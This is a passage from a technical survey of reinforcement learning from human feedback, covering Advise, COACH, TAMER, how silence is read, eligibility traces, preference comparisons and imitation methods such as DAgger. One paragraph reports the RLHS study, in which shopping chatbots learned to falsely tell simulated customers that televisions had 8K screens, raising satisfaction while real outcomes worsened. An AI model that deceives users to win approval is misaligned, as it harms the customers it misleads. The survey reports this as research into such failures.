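Advise does well when the labels fit its assumptions. Griffith and colleagues tested it in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer, averaging over 500 runs. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the game's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer labelled only half the actions and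 was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger. In Pac-Man, however, it scored 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a method that converted labels into bonuses for particular actions.

Adding the labels to the reward produced loops here too. In Pac-Man, the agent sometimes moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to keep the bonus very small to stop the agent from getting stuck.

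A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values. That is true of d, which grows with praise, but the agent uses d only to compare actions within one state. It never adds d up along a path, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

### When labels mislead

The agent needs a value for C, the probability that a critique is right, and Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when that value is wrong. With a trainer who was right 80% of the time, an agent that assumed 55% learned almost as slowly as one without feedback. In both games, an agent that assumed 100% learned faster than one that assumed the correct 80%. The researchers still warn against setting C too high. At C = 1, one mistaken "wrong" sets an action's probability to zero, and multiplying by the agent's own estimate can't raise it.

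A more basic difficulty is that the rule treats mistakes as independent. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* notes that someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. Someone who thinks that reversing the car is always a mistake will label it wrong every time. With C = 0.8, three such labels make the agent about 98% sure that reversing is wrong, and further labels from the same person make it surer.

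Cederborg and colleagues also ran the first test of Advise with people. Twenty-six volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man, which paused after each move so they could judge it. A learning agent then used their labels over 1,000 games. With C set to 0.7, this agent averaged 462 on one board, compared with 426 for an agent without labels and 444 for one with a simulated trainer. On a harder board, the averages were 413, 354 and 372, respectively.

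The volunteers did better than the simulated trainer because they accepted several good strategies. The simulated trainer was based on a single winning strategy and marked any other move as bad, even when that move also led to a win. This result is more evidence of a flaw in that simulated trainer than of people's skill at training, but the flaw matters because many experiments use such trainers, and their labels can be wrong even though they are perfectly consistent.

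### Praise as a comparison

Both TAMER and Advise assume that a trainer judges an action in a given state the same way, whatever the agent was doing before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people's judgments do depend on the agent's earlier behavior.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without crossing green squares. Each participant first learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then took its usual route in two runs and the detour in the third. So everyone saw the same first step in the third run, and only the dog's history differed. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric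 shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

The advantage of an action, introduced earlier, predicts that these ratings should differ. In symbols, with Q and V for the two expected totals it compares:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose crossing the green is worth 0 in total, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour is then an improvement of 6 for a bad dog, no change for an alright dog and a loss of 4 for a good one. The table shows these invented values beside the participants' ratings.

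| The dog's history | Advantage of the detour (example) | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers mostly praised a formerly bad dog for the detour and punished the alright and good dogs for it. The bad dog's ratings differed significantly from those of each other dog, but the other two dogs' ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

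The result is strong evidence against the assumption that feedback ignores the agent's policy, but it fits less well with the idea that feedback follows the advantage. The advantage explains why the feedback changes sign when a bad dog improves. But the alright dog was doing what it always did, so the advantage predicts a rating near zero, and these trainers clearly punished it. Perhaps they had expected the dog to improve after two rounds of training, or they were comparing it with the ideal route all along.

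This pattern can mislead an agent that counts labels. Suppose a trainer praises the detour five times while the dog is learning to avoid the green, and then wants it to take the shortest route. With C = 0.8, the praise raises the agent's estimated probability that the detour is a good action above 99.9%. She would have to punish the detour five times to bring that probability back to 50%.

### How COACH uses the advantage

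MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", that expects feedback to change in this way. It belongs to a family of methods with two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a component that estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH replaces the second part with the trainer. If θ stands for the numbers that define the policy π, and f is her feedback on action a in state s, the update is

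$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

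Under this reading, praise for a good action should fade as the agent learns it. In the earlier Mountain Car example, accelerating left had an advantage of +10. If the only alternative takes ten steps longer and the agent chooses left with probability p, the advantage of left is 10(1 − p), ignoring the discount. That is 10 when the agent never chooses left, 5 when it does so half the time, 1 when it does so nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does. A trainer whose praise follows this pattern can gradually stop without telling the agent that training is over. But if she kept giving TAMER smaller and smaller rewards for the same action, it would learn to predict a weaker signal for that action and might eventually stop choosing it.

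The trainer can't see the agent's policy, so she has to estimate it by watching. Ho's thesis suggests that people can do this well. Participants watched a dog improve over eight simulated days and judged its ability after each day. On average, their judgements correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the dog would choose the right step.

They were much less willing to stop praising. In a longer version of the experiment, the dog performed perfectly for seven consecutive days. Rewards fell on average, but only 17 of the 41 participants showed a significant decline, and only 3 of those stopped rewarding the dog completely. Feedback on Sophie became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to become less frequent. Several participants explained that they gave more once they realised it was helping, so their feedback reflected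 their confidence in the method as well as Sophie's progress.

Praise that doesn't fade is mostly harmless to COACH if it goes to the best action, because it only makes the agent more likely to choose that action. It does more damage when a trainer praises good and mediocre actions equally, as the people who rewarded every step onto the path did. If every available action gets the same praise, the updates cancel on average and the agent settles on one by chance.

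### What silence means

All of these algorithms leave the policy alone when the trainer says nothing. But a trainer who almost always praises correct actions reveals something when she doesn't. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, describe such habits with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. When she thinks an action was correct she stays silent with probability μ⁺, and when she thinks it was wrong she stays silent with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

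$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

The table works this out for four trainers who each misjudge 5% of actions, when half of the agent's actions are correct.

| Trainer's habit | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that silence follows a correct action |
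|---|---|---|---|
| Usually praises, rarely punishes (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Rarely praises, usually punishes (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Usually does both (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1) | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Does each half the time (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Silence from the first trainer is nearly as strong a sign of a mistake as an explicit "wrong", while silence from the second is nearly as strong a sign of a correct action as an explicit "right". An agent that interpreted silence the same way for both trainers would usually misread one of them.

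Loftin and colleagues measured these habits in a game where a dog at the centre of the screen had to chase off rats arriving from the edges. In two studies with 105 people, some recruited from dog-training groups, trainers usually praised and rarely punished in 125 of 227 sessions. They both praised and punished in 93, mainly punished in 6 and rarely did either in 3. In a third study, with paid workers recruited online, trainers both praised and punished in 86% of the sessions that were counted and mainly praised in 11%. Drawing the dog as a robot made no significant difference to which habit people chose.

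In all three studies, few trainers mainly punished, so when silence meant anything, it signaled disapproval far more often than approval. Cederborg and colleagues found the opposite in Pac-Man, where volunteers were silent 30% of the time and agents learned faster when they treated silence as "good".

Treating silence as approval helped partly because the recorded games were fairly well played, so it steered the agent towards moves that were better than random. Cederborg and colleagues tried labelling every recorded move "good", without any human judgement, and this worked better than labelling every move "bad". The experiment can't separate this effect from what the volunteers meant by their silence.

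It also shows that telling people what silence will mean may not fix the problem. Some volunteers were told that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it had made no mistake. Agents that learned from their labels scored an average of 371 on the harder board, compared with 413 for agents that learned from labels these volunteers and others had given without instructions. When volunteers were told that silence would count against Pac-Man, the average was 410, but agents still did better if they treated that group's silence as approval.

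### Praise for what comes next

A trainer's "good" may refer to what the agent should do next rather than to what it has done. Thomaz and colleagues told Sophie's trainers that they could give feedback but could not tell her what to do. Trainers could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. If these rewards were feedback on what Sophie had done, they should have gone to the object she had just used, but for 8 people, fewer than half did.

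The clearest cases involved the empty bowl and the empty baking tray. When Sophie was facing their shelf, she had done nothing with them that deserved a reward, so a reward for either one could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards at least sometimes. In interviews, many said they were trying to direct her attention.

Sophie's algorithm ignored which object the trainer had clicked and treated every reward as praise for the current state of the kitchen. If Sophie had just turned the wrong way and a trainer clicked on the bowl to point her towards it, she learned that turning the wrong way was good. TAMER, Advise and COACH would make a similar mistake, because each credits a past action. Many trainers noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped, so the agent lost the information they were trying to convey.

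People also use praise as encouragement, which Thomaz and colleagues suggest may explain some of the bias towards praise. They suggest another reason may be that people felt Sophie ignored punishment, since her behaviour didn't visibly change after it. Cederborg and colleagues describe later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a separate button for encouragement reduced this use of the feedback signal and improved learning. A separate channel for guidance might help in the same way, though that part of the teaching would then be action advice.

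### Trainers who differ and change

Given these findings, one reading is unlikely to suit every trainer. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note that even with simulated feedback, whether these algorithms converge depends on whether the feedback is the kind they assume. They suggest that an agent could infer which kind it is getting and adapt during training.

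Some differences between people seem to come from experience. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to praise without punishing, which is a common approach among dog trainers. In Ho's longer experiment, people who had trained dogs reduced their rewards much more consistently once the dog had learned the task. An agent could learn these differences fairly easily, because a person's habits would show up within a few dozen signals.

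Changes during a session are harder for an agent to handle. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, trainers kept the same habit throughout about 85% of sessions. The most common change was from mainly praising to punishing as well, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mainly praise. If an agent had learned to read silence as disapproval, silence would then no longer mean much. The agent could detect the change by giving more weight to recent signals, but it would then have fewer signals to learn from, and a few careless ones would mislead it more easily.

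When human signals are added to a task's own reward, feedback that changes also weakens potential-based shaping, the best-known protection against positive circuits. In this method, a designer assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the normal reward when it moves from state s to s′. With γ = 1, the agent loses by moving away from the goal whatever it gained by approaching it, so these added rewards sum to zero over every circuit. Human praise rarely has this form, because a trainer would have to punish each step away exactly as much as she rewards the step back.

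Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the standard guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed, while in current systems both the learner and the feedback change during training. The paper compares twelve families of methods, including interactive human feedback and learning from preferences. According to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between how fast the extra reward adapts and how stably the agent learns is an unsolved problem.

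## Credit across longer stretches of past behaviour

Correcting for reaction time identifies the moment the trainer was responding to, but the cause of what she saw may be much earlier. Suppose the Mountain Car turns around too early on the left-hand slope, rolls through the valley and stalls just short of the top on the right. The trainer presses "bad" 0.4 seconds after the stall. TAMER's credit formula assigns this criticism to the last few pushes, which were all to the right and all correct. The mistake happened about five seconds earlier, more than thirty steps back.

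A critique can also refer to a sequence in which no single action stands out. If the trainer praises a smooth swing from one slope to the other, she means the whole swing, so a signal that credits only three or four steps misses most of what she praised.

### What the trainer can foresee

Knox and Stone, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, write that this kind of credit assignment is "no longer present with an attentive human trainer", because her judgement already takes later effects into account. TAMER's discount factor of zero has the same rationale. A trainer who knows how high the car must climb would press "bad" as it turned around too early, and the blame would go to the right push.

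This works only if the trainer sees the action, can predict its consequences, and responds without waiting for them. Tetris suits this kind of training because the pieces come slowly and a badly placed one leaves an obvious gap.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) tested TAMER with simulated trainers on a grid of 100 squares. TAMER learned well when the trainer marked whether each action matched the right policy. It did badly when the trainer rated only the immediate result of each action, because then neither the ratings nor the agent's learning accounted for later results. Shah and colleagues add that people don't typically judge actions in this second way, so the failure matters less for human trainers.

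Even far-sighted judgements cover only the situations the trainer has judged. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the route of agents that people had successfully taught to cross a maze. Of the 19 far-sighted agents, which had a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way to the goal. None of the agents with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 did. Eighteen of the 19 far-sighted agents also reached the goal from all ten squares off the best path. Some may have visited those squares during training, so the blocked route is a better test of how agents handle new situations.

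The claim also fails when the trainer can't see what matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots whose standard reward penalises large forces at the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching the robot can't see those forces. Even an attentive trainer therefore can't teach the robot to avoid them.

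Late outcomes cause a worse problem when the agent can influence what the trainer expects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on judgements from simulated customers. A customer's true score was −1 for buying a product without the feature she needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product cheaply. When customers judged the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true scores fell below zero. One chatbot had learned to say that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

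The customers were judging by what they expected to happen, and they based that expectation mostly on information from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues then simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the customer before she judged. With this change, satisfaction and true scores rose together. The chatbot can't make the simulated result more favourable by exaggerating, although the simulation can still be wrong. A language model played the customers during training, but an online study with people also found higher true scores and satisfaction.

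Trainers' standards also drift, and their attention lapses. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined ratings from the 50 people who trained agents in GUIDE. For one trainer, they paired moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart, and found very different ratings. They think trainers reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. The trainer may instead have been judging how the agent got there. Each recorded moment contained only three images, which can't show how long an agent has been wandering in the same area.

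### A fading record of past actions

If the trainer responds to a result or praises a whole manoeuvre, the agent needs to apply her signal to earlier actions too. An eligibility trace does this by keeping a fading record of recent actions, so that one signal can update many of them.

MacGlashan and colleagues used traces in Real-time COACH, a version of COACH for robots that act many times per second. It first assumes that the trainer is always d steps late. At each step, the program multiplies the trace e by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the action from d steps ago:

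$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The added term is the same as in COACH's basic update. When a signal f arrives, the program moves θ along the whole trace, so praise strengthens all the recorded actions and punishment weakens them. An action k steps older than the newest one in the trace has weight λᵏ.

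The robot in their study chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The shift was six steps, or 0.198 seconds. The program kept two traces, with λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9999.

| Time before the newest action in the trace | Weight with λ = 0.95 | Weight with λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 46% | 99.9% |
| 1 s | 21% | 99.7% |
| 3 s | 1% | 99% |
| 30 s | almost 0 | 91% |
| 2 min | almost 0 | 70% |

The trainer's +1 and −1 buttons used the short trace, and a +4 button used the long one. Pressing +4 therefore gave a stronger reward and also credited nearly everything the robot had done in the preceding minutes.

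A press of +4 has a much larger total effect than a press of +1, so a mistaken +4 would be hard to undo. The weights in the short trace add up to about 20. After 30 seconds, those in the long trace add up to about 870, and the program multiplies them by 4. If the recorded actions all push the policy in the same direction, one press of +4 moves it about 170 times as far as one press of +1.

If the trainer mostly praises, a long trace will also favour going in circles, a problem that COACH was meant to avoid. Over a session, each action receives the signal that refers to it, plus λ times the next signal, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. An agent that treats praise as reward uses the same sum, with the discount factor in place of λ.

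Shah and colleagues prove that passing later signals back to earlier actions adds noise but no bias if every signal equals the advantage of the action it refers to. Later signals then average to zero whatever the agent did earlier. Human praise doesn't follow the advantage that closely. In the robot study, the separate buttons limited the risk because the trainer could save the long trace for special occasions.

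Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy when signals are immediate rewards, because it doesn't discount future rewards. In their example, one route gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 4 and then 10. The second route is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH selects it whatever the discount factor. Their variant, E-COACH, weights each signal by the discount factor raised to the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that E-COACH converges for immediate rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages.

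### Training a robot with COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot could drive forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing. A co-author used a Nintendo Wii controller to train it to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

Three of the behaviours were direct responses to the ball: following it, approaching it when far away and backing off when near, and backing off when near and turning away when far. The other two combined simpler skills. In one, the robot travelled back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, after the trainer had taught it to approach and then turn away from each object separately.

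To teach the last behaviour, driving to the cylinder, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. The long trace credited the turn towards the cylinder, the approach and the stop together. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time spent checking them. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on both combinations. It failed at luring because its credit window covered only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so feedback could not reach the start of the manoeuvre. It failed to travel back and forth because, while learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball.

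MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting in a simpler test. They used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot drove forward.

This happens because TAMER handles shrinking rewards poorly. Suppose the quick rewards added up to a prediction of 10 for staying, and the prediction for driving forward was 5. A single reward of 1 is less than the expected 10, so the program lowers its prediction for staying. If that prediction falls below 5, the robot drives forward. COACH avoids this because it doesn't predict signals.

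Only the luring task tested credit over long stretches, and TAMER had no mechanism for it. The study shows that an expert who knows how COACH works can use a long trace to teach a sequence quickly. But it had only one trainer, reported no success rates over repeated sessions, and doesn't show whether an ordinary person would know when to press +4.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used much shorter traces for an agent that learned from images in Minecraft. Each feedback signal covered at most ten steps, but with λ = 0.35 the last three steps get about 96% of the weight, so the ten-step limit has little effect. Two of the researchers trained the agent to walk to a block and to patrol a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 signals.

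Arumugam and colleagues warn that a credit window may include behaviour the trainer did not mean to judge. In their comparison with Deep TAMER, for example, Deep TAMER's windows reached back as far as two seconds, so successive signals overlapped and the agent got stuck turning one way and then the other. A wider window can include an earlier mistake, but it also credits more actions unrelated to the signal.

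### Judging whole clips

A person can also judge a recorded stretch of behaviour after watching all of it. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. This removes the reaction-time problem, since each answer applies to a known pair of clips. The program still has to divide the credit among the steps in them.

Their program trains a model that predicts a reward r̂ for every step. It adds up the predictions over each clip and converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

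$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_A \hat r\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_A \hat r\right) + \exp\left(\sum_B \hat r\right)}$$

If the person chooses A, training raises the prediction equally for every step in A and lowers it equally for every step in B. Suppose A contains seven correct pushes of the car and three wrong ones, while B contains four correct and six wrong. The prediction for correct pushes goes up seven times and down four times, and the prediction for wrong pushes goes up three times and down six times. Whatever the clips have in common cancels out, which leaves three changes upward for correct pushes and three downward for wrong ones. The program therefore learns something about both kinds of push without knowing which push the person noticed.

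An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the predicted rewards and learns which early actions lead to high rewards later, so the person doesn't have to foresee as much as a TAMER trainer. However, the agent needs far more practice. Learning to stay level with other cars in a driving game took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons from people were usually slightly less useful than those a program computed from the true reward, though each human result came from a single run. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

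Christiano and colleagues found that people had to make many more comparisons to get the same results when they judged single frames instead of clips. The agent learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short clip. In the game Q*bert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

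### What a sum leaves open

Adding the same number to every step's reward changes the totals for two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips can't reveal that number. The number matters when the agent can end the task. In Mountain Car, the agent normally gets a reward of −1 per step. If the learned rewards were all 2 higher, it would get +1 per step and do better by never reaching the top, yet every comparison would be the same. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour. They removed those endings to avoid revealing the goal, but doing so also prevents this problem.

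A sum of rewards also ignores the situations in which a clip begins and ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip stops. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape lowers the second clip's sum, while the coming crash isn't in the first clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

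Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how much worse a clip leaves the agent than the best possible behaviour would have. If V*(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s, and chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Suppose two ten-step clips of Mountain Car start where the best driver would need 60 more steps. The first ends where she would need 50 more, so its regret is −60 − (−10 − 50) = 0. The second ends where she would need 65 more, so its regret is 15. Under the game's own reward, both clips sum to −10, so the sum model predicts that people will have no preference, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip almost every time.

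In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's choices better than sums of reward did, and agents trained with the regret model tended to perform better. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on sums sometimes are not. However, their model assumes that people can recognise good actions, which is less likely when they don't know the task. TAMER makes a similar assumption about its trainers.

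Regret is also the sum of how far each action falls short of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) therefore examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by summed reward. The program learns a score for how good each action is in the long run and treats it as an immediate reward. If the score were accurate, the agent could take the highest-scoring action at each step, as TAMER does.

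### From running scores to comparisons

GUIDE added each of the trainer's continuous ratings to the game's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 learned from the total, so it could credit an early action for ratings and rewards that came much later.

The two maze games kept this from encouraging the agent to go in circles. They subtracted 1 from the agent's reward for every step, and ratings ranged from −1 to 1, so even the highest rating only cancelled this penalty. A game without a step penalty would not have this protection.

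The 50 people who trained agents for Zhang and colleagues had no previous knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. In the mazes, the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent within 15 seconds. Each trainer gave feedback for ten minutes, and a model that had learned to imitate their ratings then supplied the feedback for another ten. Among the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat that algorithm by a large margin and an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

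Zhang and colleagues also report a significant correlation between test scores and agent performance, but they give the coefficient as 7.522. A correlation can't exceed 1, so at least that figure is wrong.

If a trainer's standards change over ten minutes, a model that imitates her ratings has to fit contradictory numbers. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE turns the same recorded ratings into comparisons. It compares every pair among ten consecutive moments, which span five seconds, for a total of 45 comparisons. It prefers the moment with the higher rating, but records no preference if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating scale. A trainer who has gradually become stricter lowers both ratings in a pair by about the same amount, so the comparison stays the same.

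The agents then trained without a person for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. Pref-GUIDE outperformed GUIDE in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 trainers who scored highest on the tests, but it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze when the feedback came from all 50. Removing either the five-second window or the no-preference margin made the agents perform worse.

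A second version, which did best overall, trained a separate model for each of the 50 people and let the models vote on each comparison. In both mazes, its agents outperformed agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Voting worked better in the mazes than training one model on everyone's data, probably because people rated similar behaviour differently.

The comparisons don't correct for response delay. The moments are half a second apart, so if a trainer is half a second slower than the program assumes, each rating goes to the wrong moment. Ji and Chen used the same window and margin for everyone, but suggest using a warm-up session to find better settings for each person.

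## How a human-chosen action teaches the agent

During a demonstration, the computer stores each state together with the key the driver was pressing. This avoids the need to match a signal to an action, which is much of the difficulty with critiques.

### Copying a recording

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from a recording, treats it as a set of labelled examples. A Mountain Car run of N steps gives N pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ*), where sᵢ is the car's position and velocity and aᵢ* is the driver's choice of left, coast or right. The program looks for the policy that disagrees with her least often:

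$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_i) \neq a_i^*\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the policy picks a different action from the driver and 0 when it picks the same one.

Credit assignment is simple here because the driver has already done it. She reversed up the left-hand slope because she knew it would help her climb the right-hand one several seconds later. The recording pairs those early states with the action "left", and the program only has to copy that action, without using a reward or a discount factor.

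### How small errors compound

A cloned policy works best in states like those in the recording, but its own mistakes can take it into states the driver never visited. There it has nothing to copy, so it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result that a policy with error probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps.

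*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) has a short argument for the square. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the agent is completely lost from then on, it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2} \quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

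If an agent averages one mistake per thousand steps, and its first mistake loses that step and every later one, it loses an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If each mistake lost only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

This is the worst case, and in many tasks a mistake does less harm. Ross and colleagues use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In Mountain Car u is small, because a wrong push slows the car only a little and the car soon returns to a state the expert also passed through, but u could be enormous when driving on a mountain road.

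Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to T instead of T². The result requires the program to minimise the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a*|s) over the recording, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a recorded action a low probability. The proof also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the agent can represent the expert's policy exactly. People don't always do the same thing in the same state, and Foster and colleagues show that for experts who vary, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable.

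Errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In their simulation of one such system, random commands eventually did better than any learned policy. The proof applies to smooth, deterministic policies. Common robotics practices, such as choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without observing again in between, avoid the problem. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help.

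### Labels for the agent's own states

More recordings of good driving don't necessarily help, since a good driver rarely shows how to get out of trouble. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The program runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert names the correct action for each of those states.
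4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy to the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes step 3 as the expert deciding whether she agrees with the agent's action and, if not, what the agent should have done. Her answer therefore contains a critique, but it also gives the right action for a known state.

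After roughly T rounds, at least one of the policies makes no more than about Tε mistakes plus a constant, so mistakes grow linearly with T. ε is the error rate of the best available policy over all the states collected. The guarantee is therefore useful only if some policy can do well in all of those states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the bound doesn't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

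Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert supplying the steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A policy cloned from the expert's laps kept falling off however many it learned from, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance and so never showed what to do right next to one.

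A recent experiment tested the choice of states separately from the amount of data. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. With 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, the arm succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on states the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the labels from the teacher's runs to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%. The teacher was a program with complete information about the scene, so its labels were consistent, and a person's labels would probably help less.

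DAgger also can't fix a policy that fails for other reasons. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), cloned agents scored 0% both before and after DAgger on two tasks that involved marking animals in images.

People find the labelling awkward. *HG-DAgger* (2018) points out that in basic DAgger the person's choice may never take effect, although people rely on seeing how a system responds in order to control it well. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) asked people to label a robot's movements afterwards, and they seemed to have trouble doing so. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), letting the expert's actions take effect some of the time makes the system oscillate, because control constantly switches between person and policy, and this also makes correction difficult.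 Many teams use takeovers instead. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, used them because the recordings supplied by the organisers showed only clean, successful folds.

### Advice that persists

Action advice takes effect while the agent is running. But if each piece of advice lasted only one step, the trainer would have to say "left" more than six times a second to steer the car.

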